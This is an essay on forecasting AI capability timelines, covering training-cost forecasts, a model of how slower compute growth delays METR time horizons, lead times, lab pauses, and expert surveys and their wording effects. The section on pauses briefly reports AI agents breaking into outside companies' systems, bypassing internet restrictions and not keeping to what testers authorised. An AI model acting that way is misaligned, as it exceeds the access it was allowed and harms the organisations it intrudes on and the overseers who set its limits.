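By 2023, at least a year before the superforecasters' deadline, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run had already passed their forecast of $35 million. The estimate was still less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion, so the superforecasters were nearer at that point. Measured as a ratio, Cotra's forecast becomes the better one once the largest run costs more than about $187 million, where both forecasts are off by a factor of 5.3. Astral Codex Ten found that she came close on spending, which would put the largest runs above that threshold.

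Her forecast of a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was probably still too high, and in 2022 she had lowered her odds of a run that expensive by then. She also expected that the developer of the most expensive run would never release it, and that it would cost two to eight times as much as the largest public one. If she was right about that, outsiders can't fully check her forecast against actual spending.

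The superforecasters had the advantage of making their forecasts after Cotra made hers, and about an earlier date, but they were still wrong. One reason is that some of them didn't know the current figures. According to Hadshar, some used outdated data on chip prices and unknowingly predicted that compute would cost more in the future than it already did. People who train models for a living would be less likely to make that mistake, even if they know little about investors.

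The superforecasters' long-run path looks even harder to defend, because it implies that the largest training run in 2050 will cost about $300 million. In late October 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #192*, listed a $63 billion debt deal that Anthropic had made to pay for TPUs, Google's AI chips. That is about 200 times the superforecasters' figure for 2050, though it isn't the price of a training run, since the chips will also serve customers and will last for years.

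### What happens if compute growth slows?

Limited budgets can also make forecasts that extend a fast trend too early. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated how much later long time horizons would arrive if compute grew more slowly. They started from two roughly exponential trends: the growth of METR's time horizon from 2019 to 2025, and the growth of OpenAI's research compute over about the same years.

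Their model connects the two in steps. A system's time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E, and new ideas get harder to find as A rises:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A soon settles into growing λ/β times as fast. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, and get

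growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. They estimate γ at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.89.

Suppose research compute grows 4x a year. The time horizon then grows about 3.4x a year, doubling every seven months, which is METR's original trend. If compute growth drops to 2x a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon doubles about every 14 months.

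This proportional relationship requires γ to stay constant as models grow. To test that, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in training compute but not in algorithms, so they used two families released in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope for both families explained about 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon. Adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute raised this to 95%.

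The fit held over roughly a ten-thousandfold range of training compute, with some flattening among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive. It also tests only half of the theory, because comparing models with identical algorithms can show what extra training compute does, but not whether algorithms improve in proportion to the compute researchers use for experiments.

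The projection uses OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025, and extends them at the 2029–2030 growth rate. On this path, compute growth stays near its historical pace until around 2028 and then slows. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies.

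The delay is longer at 80% reliability because the 80% time horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, so more of its growth has to happen at the slower pace. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability needs less growth and arrives only two years late. If the flattening among the largest models is real, though, that delay grows to seven years.

### From a decision to usable compute

Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI that compute growth will slow because lead times are getting longer. The lead time is the time between deciding to invest and having working chips. In that time, a company has to find a site and a power supply, order the chips, and wait for other firms to build and deliver.

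Lead times make fast growth riskier for whoever pays for it. If training compute grows 3.6x a year, as Epoch estimates, a company with a one-year lead time has to order 3.6 times the compute it now uses. With a two-year lead time it has to order 13 times as much, and with three years, 47 times. Falling chip prices reduce the bill, but the company still has to commit the money long before it knows whether the models will earn it back.

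Investors might refuse to pay for a tenfold larger project until they have seen what the last one produced. As an invented example, suppose building takes one year, and training and judging the result takes another six months. Compute then grows tenfold every 18 months, or 4.6x a year. If building takes two years instead, compute grows only 2.5x a year. If algorithms also improve 3x a year, the wait for a capability that needs 10,000 times today's effective compute rises from 3.5 years to 4.6. In this example, an extra year of building delays the capability by about a year, with no change in anyone's opinion of the technology.

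Lead times also make later years harder to forecast than the next year or two. Companies have already ordered most of the compute they will use in the next year or two, so new investment can't add much to it, while a forecast for 2035 depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

Companies can reallocate their existing chips much faster than they can buy new ones. Whitfill and colleagues assume, based on Epoch data on OpenAI, that training takes a tenth of research compute and experiments take the rest. A company in that position could in principle make its largest training run ten times bigger without buying anything, if it stopped its experiments. At Epoch's 10.7x annual growth in effective compute, that increase would otherwise take almost a year.

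### Did faster progress in 2026 need more compute?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits research on algorithms, so in their model extra researchers, human or artificial, add nothing without more compute for experiments. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on the same chips. They say that their forecasts hold only until such a process starts.

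The paper's appendix relaxes this assumption and lets human research staff contribute too. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, because OpenAI's staff has been growing only 1.6x a year. In the appendix formula, time horizons grow 2.6x a year when compute grows 4x a year, and halving compute growth reduces that to 1.7x. If AI systems did the work of researchers and made effective research labour grow 5x a year instead of 1.6x, time horizons would grow 2.4x a year even with the slower compute growth.

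In November 2026, METR published findings from 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

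This should not have happened if compute alone set the pace. The finding doesn't completely refute the model, because METR's statement covers only training compute, while the model also counts compute for experiments, which might have grown faster. METR's evidence also comes from only one company, and readers can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could speed up other developers.

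Time horizons have also recently doubled about every four months, faster than Whitfill and colleagues' seven-month baseline. However, the measurements of long tasks are uncertain. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

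The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks METR's measured trend overstates what AI does in practice. He compared it with OpenAI's data on its own internal work. The length of the real tasks that AI completed there at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

None of this tests the 2033 date, because the slowdown in OpenAI's plan doesn't begin until about 2028. The plan may also be out of date. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that he expected more investment in AI infrastructure than he had in December. If compute growth slows as OpenAI planned, METR's findings suggest that the growth of time horizons would slow by less than Whitfill and colleagues projected, since AI would be doing some of the research.

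### Pauses and withheld models

Companies can also delay a capability even when they have the money and chips for it. In August 2026, after agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, which had found that its own models broke into outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

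In late September OpenAI went further and paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Days later Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably kept to what testers authorised it to do.

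OpenAI did not stay paused for long, at least in public. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, about seven weeks after the report about GPT-6.1. The release suggests that OpenAI had at least resumed testing its most capable models, though it doesn't show how much of the new model's training came before the pause.

A two-week pause in training has little effect on a forecast of when a capability will exist. It delays the lab by at most two weeks, and probably less, because the lab's suppliers keep building data centres and its researchers can keep working on algorithms. Slower growth causes a longer delay. In the example of the 10,000-fold gap, it added 2.7 years.

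Release decisions affect when the public gets a capability much more than when it first exists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could carry out advanced cyberattacks in September 2026, and OpenAI rated it "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. But Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get those abilities in full. Someone who had forecast that AI would be able to do this by the end of 2026 would have been right, but OpenAI's policy would have made them wrong if they had forecast public access by then.

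METR's report on Anthropic named three models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased when the report was published on 5 November. It also found an unreleased model from 2022.

When companies keep models unreleased, outsiders have to forecast from incomplete data. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who plots only Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in 2026, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. The sustained acceleration becomes clear only when the plot includes the internal models. An Anthropic employee and an equally careful outsider could therefore use the same method and reach different forecasts.

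A coordinated slowdown would affect dates more than any single company's pause. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

OpenAI proposed in November using "pretraining perplexity" to pace development, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, and it falls with the prediction error that scaling laws describe. A limit on how quickly perplexity may fall would restrict compute and algorithmic progress together, because a developer can use either to lower perplexity. If companies adopted such a limit, forecasters would use the growth rate the companies had negotiated instead of estimating one from past data.

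### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

A forecaster has to decide whether a date should allow for such choices, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that its position had been unclear. Its supplementary materials implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technological causes, such as government intervention. But its forecasters hadn't thought much about the question, and some had assumed that the dates didn't allow for these slowdowns.

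In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That date is hard to interpret because readers couldn't tell whether it included any chance that a government would step in. Since August, the group has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It considers this more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown are.

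Three months later the forecasts changed a lot, and METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define it roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks arrival in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and notes that any pause or agreed slowdown would delay it.

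The August and November conditions differ slightly. Read literally, the August condition wasn't met in 2026, because development didn't go as fast as was technically feasible when OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training. The November condition probably still held, since a pause of a few weeks is unlikely to count as a "substantial" slowdown. Both conditions leave economics in the forecast, because the group's model still includes limits on investment and chips, which also depend on people's choices. In practice, the conditions exclude decisions to slow AI down on purpose but keep decisions about how much to spend.

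Readers who have their own view of politics can combine it with a conditional forecast. For example, if the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 were 60% without a deliberate slowdown and 10% with one, a reader who thought a slowdown was 30% likely would put the overall chance at 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A conditional forecast also helps people decide whether to slow AI down, because they need to know what will happen if they don't. Lifland and colleagues use theirs this way, arguing that the dates make it urgent to pause or slow down.

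The most obvious drawback is that forecasters are harder to hold accountable. If governments stop the largest training runs in spring 2027 and no such system appears that year, nobody can mark the forecast wrong, because its condition failed. A shorter or partial pause would leave people arguing about whether it was "substantial". People also easily drop the condition when they repeat the forecast, and a reader who sees only "2027" will think it predicts what will happen rather than what could.

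Whether people slow AI down also depends on how quickly it advances. The pauses of 2026 happened because capable systems did alarming things. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and people deliberately slow AI down in 60% of the fast cases and 20% of the slow ones. Only a third of the cases without a slowdown are then fast. A forecaster who means "given that nobody slows down" should therefore put the chance of fast progress at 33%, while one who means "if nobody were to intervene" should put it at 50%. The AI Futures Project's wording in August suggests the second meaning, which is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to intervene. But nobody can check that kind of forecast against the years without a slowdown, because they would include too few of the cases in which AI was advancing fast.

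## What do AI researchers answer when surveys ask each question?

AI Impacts also tells researchers to ignore some human choices when they estimate dates. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. It sends the survey to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 21 months after the researchers answered.

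### What "feasible" means in the surveys

For single tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that could pass for a hit, the survey question is when the task will become "feasible". In 2023, Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible once "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to, and to ignore whether the lab would choose to.

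Two other questions cover all human work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions leave out work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both come with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." If hospitals would keep their surgeons for ten years after machines could replace them, respondents shouldn't add those ten years to their answers.

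These instructions exclude a lab's decision to build a particular system and the public's decision to use it, but not the decisions that set the lab's budget. Whether a machine works "more cheaply" also depends on chip prices and wages, so one that could do every job at twice the cost of a human wouldn't qualify. Answers to the HLMI question are also conditional on human scientific activity continuing "without major negative disruption", though it's unclear whether a government limit on large training runs would count as such a disruption.

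Respondents still have to give a date, which reflects both their view of the methods and their guess about budgets. In 2023 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper by 2042. The forecast doesn't show whether methods or budgets influenced it more.

Some respondents tried to judge feasibility without giving a date by writing "never" or "infinity" in the field for a number of years. Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100,000,000 years and found that the exact number made no difference to the results. This is a sensible way to draw a curve of probability against time, but it records "nobody can build this" and "this will take extremely long" as the same answer.

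Most respondents also don't work in the labs that the definition mentions. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, the survey team thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Many respondents therefore estimate what a leading lab could do in a year without having seen its unreleased models.

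### Two dates for nearly the same event

In every survey, the researchers put FAOL decades later than HLMI. If respondents follow the instructions, FAOL should come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

| Year of the answers | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap |
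|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for 2022 and 2023 are from Grace and colleagues, and the dates for 2024 are from Portfolio. Each question went to only some of the respondents in each survey.

The 2016 survey had the same problem. Its combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the survey, gives the median answers for FAOL as a 10% chance within 50 years and a 50% chance within 100. So the typical respondent gave FAOL only a 10% chance by a date when the combined forecast already made HLMI more likely than not, even though HLMI practically implies FAOL.

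Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they list several possible causes. One is that some respondents took adoption into account in the FAOL question despite the instruction, and estimated when machines would actually replace everyone. The researchers suspect this from testing the questions, but did not measure how many respondents did it.

The survey also gives evidence against another possible explanation, that respondents think of "occupations" as including manual skill and "tasks" as mostly mental. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, respondents most often named one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56), some of whom do need skilled hands.

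Only the HLMI question also tells respondents to assume no major disruption to science, so perhaps they put FAOL later because they fear one. For that to explain the gap, they would have to think a severe disruption fairly likely. Suppose they gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2116 if nothing went wrong. For disruption alone to bring FAOL down to 50% by the same year, they would have to expect a 37.5% chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent it altogether.

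The 2116 date looks even stranger next to the forecasts for single tasks. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks in 2023, and respondents expected the last to be solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, with a 50% chance by 2050. They expected publishable proofs in top mathematics journals by 2045 and the electrical wiring of a new house by 2040. Thirty-nine tasks are a small sample of human work, and a job may need abilities that none of them covers. Still, if the last occupations to be automated are in computing, mathematics and science, it's hard to see which technical obstacle would take another 66 years to overcome.

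The gap also nearly halved between 2022 and 2024, though it should have stayed roughly constant if it were simply the time that firms and customers need to adopt a finished technology. The ratio changed much less. Measured from the year of each survey, respondents put FAOL between 3.7 and 4.1 times as far away as HLMI. They may expect adoption to speed up along with AI. Or they may have a general sense of how fast AI is moving, and give a much larger number for the same speed when the question is about whole occupations. Three surveys are too few to tell which explanation is right.

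Thinking through examples first could have that effect. Before answering about FAOL, respondents had to say when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be replaced last. Having just looked for a job that machines can't do, they may well give a later date for all jobs.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

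AI Impacts also randomly varies how it asks the question. Half the respondents see three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half see three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate how likely the milestone is by each. A person with a settled view should give the same forecast either way. For example, someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance within 20 years can answer "20 years" on one form or "50%" on the other.

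In 2023, respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability of HLMI put the 50% point 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues had seen the same effect in earlier surveys and don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The headline date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups' answers and matches neither group's own estimate.

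If effective compute grows 2.5x a year, as Cotra forecasts, it will grow about six-million-fold in 17 years. Two people who share that forecast but give dates 17 years apart would have to disagree by that factor about how much compute HLMI requires. AI Impacts assigned respondents to a form at random, so the groups are unlikely to have differed that much in their views about machine learning. More probably, many respondents had no estimate of the requirement in mind and produced a date when the form asked for one.

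The wording effect is also larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, the finding that drew most attention. That change is probably real, because both surveys used both forms of the question, and even the half of the 2023 respondents who gave the longer wait put it at 34 years, compared with 37 years for the 2022 respondents overall. A change between surveys that use the same wording is better evidence than the date in any one of them.

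To turn the answers into one date, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls. The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. If a respondent gives FAOL a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 25% within 50, the year their chance reaches 50% lies beyond anything they were thinking about, so it depends on the shape of the curve.

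Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everybody else. All the respondents had published at the same few venues, so they had read much of the same research. The gap suggests that something other than technical knowledge affects the dates, though it doesn't show that either group was wrong.

The researchers revised their estimate of when HLMI will exist by 14 years, but their answers to other questions hardly changed. In all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. Respondents answered both questions on the assumption that HLMI exists, so they didn't have to estimate when it would. Round numbers such as 20% and 80% may hide small changes, however, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

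For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved much more, mostly because it was further away. Since a year had passed between surveys, the average wait for the tasks fell by two years, from eight to six, which is a quarter. The wait for HLMI fell by a little over a third.

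### When a milestone has to be public

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in late 2019 and published the results as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They asked when milestones would be achieved and made public, so the answers depend partly on when labs decide to build a system and announce it. AI Impacts tries to exclude such decisions from its questions.

That wording lets outsiders check whether the forecast came true, whereas nobody can observe the day on which a leading lab *could* have built something within a year.

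The change of wording should produce later dates, but the two surveys' overall forecasts can't be used to measure how much later, because the surveys also defined human-level machine intelligence differently. Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave a 50% chance of it by 2060, almost the same as in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022, but the definition they were given only required machines to do *almost* every task. That easier target may have cancelled out the effect of the stricter wording.

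Their survey is more informative about how stable the dates are. They resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, and that group's date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, but it was as large as the later shift in the opposite direction that made headlines.

A more recent question has an answer that is easier to check. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours, as measured by METR. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

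The same groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours in April, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Long lead times for chips may explain why they agreed more about the near date than the distant one. Even for the near date, the outcome depends on organisations' choices as well as the technology, because a company has to build the model and METR has to test it.

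### Changing the money instead of the date

A survey can also keep the technology the same and vary the resources. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of a given input. The inputs were researchers' effort, the falling cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

Respondents thought the cost of computing mattered most, and researchers' effort and better algorithms least, but they disagreed widely and saw all five factors as substantial. Grace and colleagues take the fairly even ratings as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

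The comparison between inputs is somewhat uneven because, for the cost of computing, "half" meant half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the price had really fallen 100-fold in ten years, respondents had to imagine a tenfold fall, so a dollar at the end of the decade would buy a tenth as much computing as it actually did. Halving the funding leaves half as many dollars. Respondents could be expected to rate the cut in computing as worse because it is larger.

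The answers on funding also conflict with the formula that turns a compute requirement into a date. If money only buys compute, halving it delays a developer by the time effective compute takes to double, which is less than four months at Epoch AI's rate of 10.7x a year and about nine months at Cotra's 2.5x. Respondents who thought progress would have been much slower with half the funding must believe that money does more than this, for example by paying for experiments that lead to better algorithms, or they may have misread the question. Grace's team thinks some did, because suspiciously many people answered that halving an input would have either left progress unchanged or eliminated it.

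For *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 attendees of a 2009 conference on human-level AI. Most expected human-level AI within decades, but they were sceptical that massive funding would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches. This is also a judgment about methods, because people who think the field lacks an idea won't expect more money for existing ideas to bring the date forward.

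Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee came closest to asking about feasibility alone. In 2018 they asked attendees at three AI conferences what share of paid human tasks AI could already automate, and the median answer was 22% (*Forecasting Extreme Labor Displacement*, 2020). Answering this required no forecast of chips, budgets or new ideas, because the question was about existing AI. The respondents also expected the share to reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten, which does depend on all three. Checking the 22% would still take a lot of work, because somebody would have to try to automate a large sample of jobs with 2018 techniques.

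A small poll from October 2026 shows that researchers' answers to the two questions are only loosely connected. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 66% said that AGI already exists or will within five years, and 52.4% said that reaching it takes a fundamental breakthrough. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 researchers gave both answers. Someone who heard only their answer about timing could wrongly conclude that they think today's methods are enough.

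### Asking when experts will agree that AGI exists

In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in two parts. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panel members first gave the chance that, before 2100, a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Then, assuming this would happen, they estimated the year. The median expert put the chance at 80%. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

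Splitting the question lets people who doubt that AGI will ever come express that doubt as a probability instead of inventing a date in the distant future. Readers then have to combine the two answers to find the year by which the typical expert thinks AGI is more likely than not. A person who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their overall chance would reach 50% only after 2050, in the year by which they gave AGI a 62.5% chance of existing if it is ever built. The calculation is approximate for the panel as a whole, because the median answers to the two parts may come from different people.

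The 80% depends on more than whether AGI can be built. The remaining 20% includes the chance that nobody can build it, but also the chances that somebody could and nobody does, that it arrives after 2100, and that it exists but most of the panel denies it. The panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, so its members may also disagree about what counts as AGI.

The institute uses agreement because there is no accepted test for AGI, and a forecast needs an event to settle it. A vote can be counted, but forecasters then have to predict their colleagues' opinions, which may not match whether AGI exists. A company might have such a system for months before the panel hears of it, or panel members might accept a system that does well in demonstrations but later fails in ordinary work.

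Cybernews' poll suggests that researchers could disagree widely even when they have all read the same definition. Of those polled, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% said that nobody can build it. A panel deciding by majority would answer "not yet" until enough people in the middle changed their minds. The date of agreement therefore depends largely on when they are convinced, which depends on how strictly they read the definition as well as on what AI can do.

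The institute itself once blurred the difference. In an earlier question about AI progress by 2030, it asked experts what share of the panel would say that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of that scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post about the panel, the institute reworded the report after the blogger titotal criticised the error.

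The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can be very different from the chance that a majority will choose it. An expert who is sure that 23% will choose "rapid" sees no chance of a majority. Another who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it, and otherwise expects nobody to, also gives an expected share of 23%, but sees a 23% chance of a majority. Neither expert's answer is the chance that progress will be rapid, since both would have given the same figure if they believed most of their colleagues would be wrong.

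## How good have AI researchers been at judging what can be built?

Building a capability proves that it was possible, but failing to build it, for however long, doesn't prove that it's impossible. The record may therefore overstate the accuracy of researchers who say "possible" and understate the accuracy of those who say "impossible".

In the 1960s, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed what is now called his first law, that an eminent old scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, while one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Some of that pattern would appear even if scientists knew nothing. Suppose researchers judge 200 proposed capabilities by tossing a coin, and call 100 of them possible and 100 impossible. Half of each group is feasible, and engineers build 30 from each over the next 20 years. Thirty positive claims have then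 turned out right and 30 negative claims wrong, while the other 140 remain open. Anyone who counts only the settled claims will conclude that researchers are always right when they say "possible" and always wrong when they say "impossible".

A fairer test would compare the share of each group that engineers built. In the example the shares are equal, which shows that the researchers were guessing. If researchers could tell the two groups apart, engineers might have built 55 of the "possible" capabilities and 5 of the "impossible" ones. This comparison needs a full list of claims, including forgotten ones, and nobody seems to have compiled one for AI.

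Clarke's law is probably partly right. Someone who calls a thing impossible has to rule out every method, including those nobody has invented, while someone who calls it possible needs only one method that works. Claims of impossibility are easier to get right when they are limited to known methods, and researchers can sometimes prove them.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what the perceptron, an early neural network with a single layer of adjustable weights, can compute. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. No choice of weights lets it compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Either input alone must give 1, so both weights must exceed t. The output must be 0 when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. The weights then add up to more than 2t, which is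 at least t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

The proof still holds, but many researchers extended its conclusion about one method to neural networks in general and gave up on them. A second layer of weights is enough to compute the function, and nearly every leading AI system now uses a network with many layers.

Claims that a capability can be built have also fared badly. In the 1980s many researchers thought that programs could match human specialists if the specialists supplied enough rules, and companies and governments spent heavily on the idea. The programs worked in narrow areas but broke easily outside them, and the funders withdrew. This did not strictly refute the claim, since more rules might have worked. In its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) blames over-promising for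 several such losses of funding, known as "winters", and says that AI researchers learned from them to avoid speculating about the future.

### What researchers believed about scaling

Surveys record what a whole field believed at one time, so they avoid the problem of remembering only famous claims. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, on their views of the field. The survey took place in May and June 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

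One statement, close to a pure feasibility judgment, was that scaling up "established existing techniques" with all the compute and data that could exist this century would be enough to practically solve any important problem or application in NLP. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but on average they guessed that 47% of their colleagues would. This was the largest gap between guess and result of any item.

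Even a researcher who expected scaling to solve 95% of the important problems should have disagreed with the statement, because it covers all of them. The deadline is the end of the century, so it's too early to say that the 83% who disagreed were right, and they can't be shown to be wrong until scaling has solved every important problem.

Their answers to related questions were bolder. Half agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same of strong assumptions that experts design into a system, such as a universal grammar. The language models that have since come to dominate the field were built with neither and learned grammar from text. Some important problem might still need a built-in grammar, but this looks much less likely than it did to half the respondents in 2022. These answers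 surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most cited systems of the time already took very little from linguistics.

The survey's sample was small and somewhat skewed. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the people who qualified. Of the respondents, 73% worked in academia and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. Industry labs did the largest training runs, so the 17% figure mostly reflects the views of researchers outside those labs.

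Three years later AAAI surveyed AI researchers for its report, and about 76% of the respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. The Decoder reports that 475 people were surveyed, of whom 67% were academics and 53% were based in North America.

The question is less precise than the one from 2022. It specifies no amount of compute or date, and it leaves respondents to decide what counts as AGI and as a current approach. The wording covers every approach in use, though many people have read it as a question about language models, as in The Decoder's headline. Respondents also chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. Only 31% chose the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body, and AAAI warns that this group was self-selected. The same caution applies to the questions on AGI.

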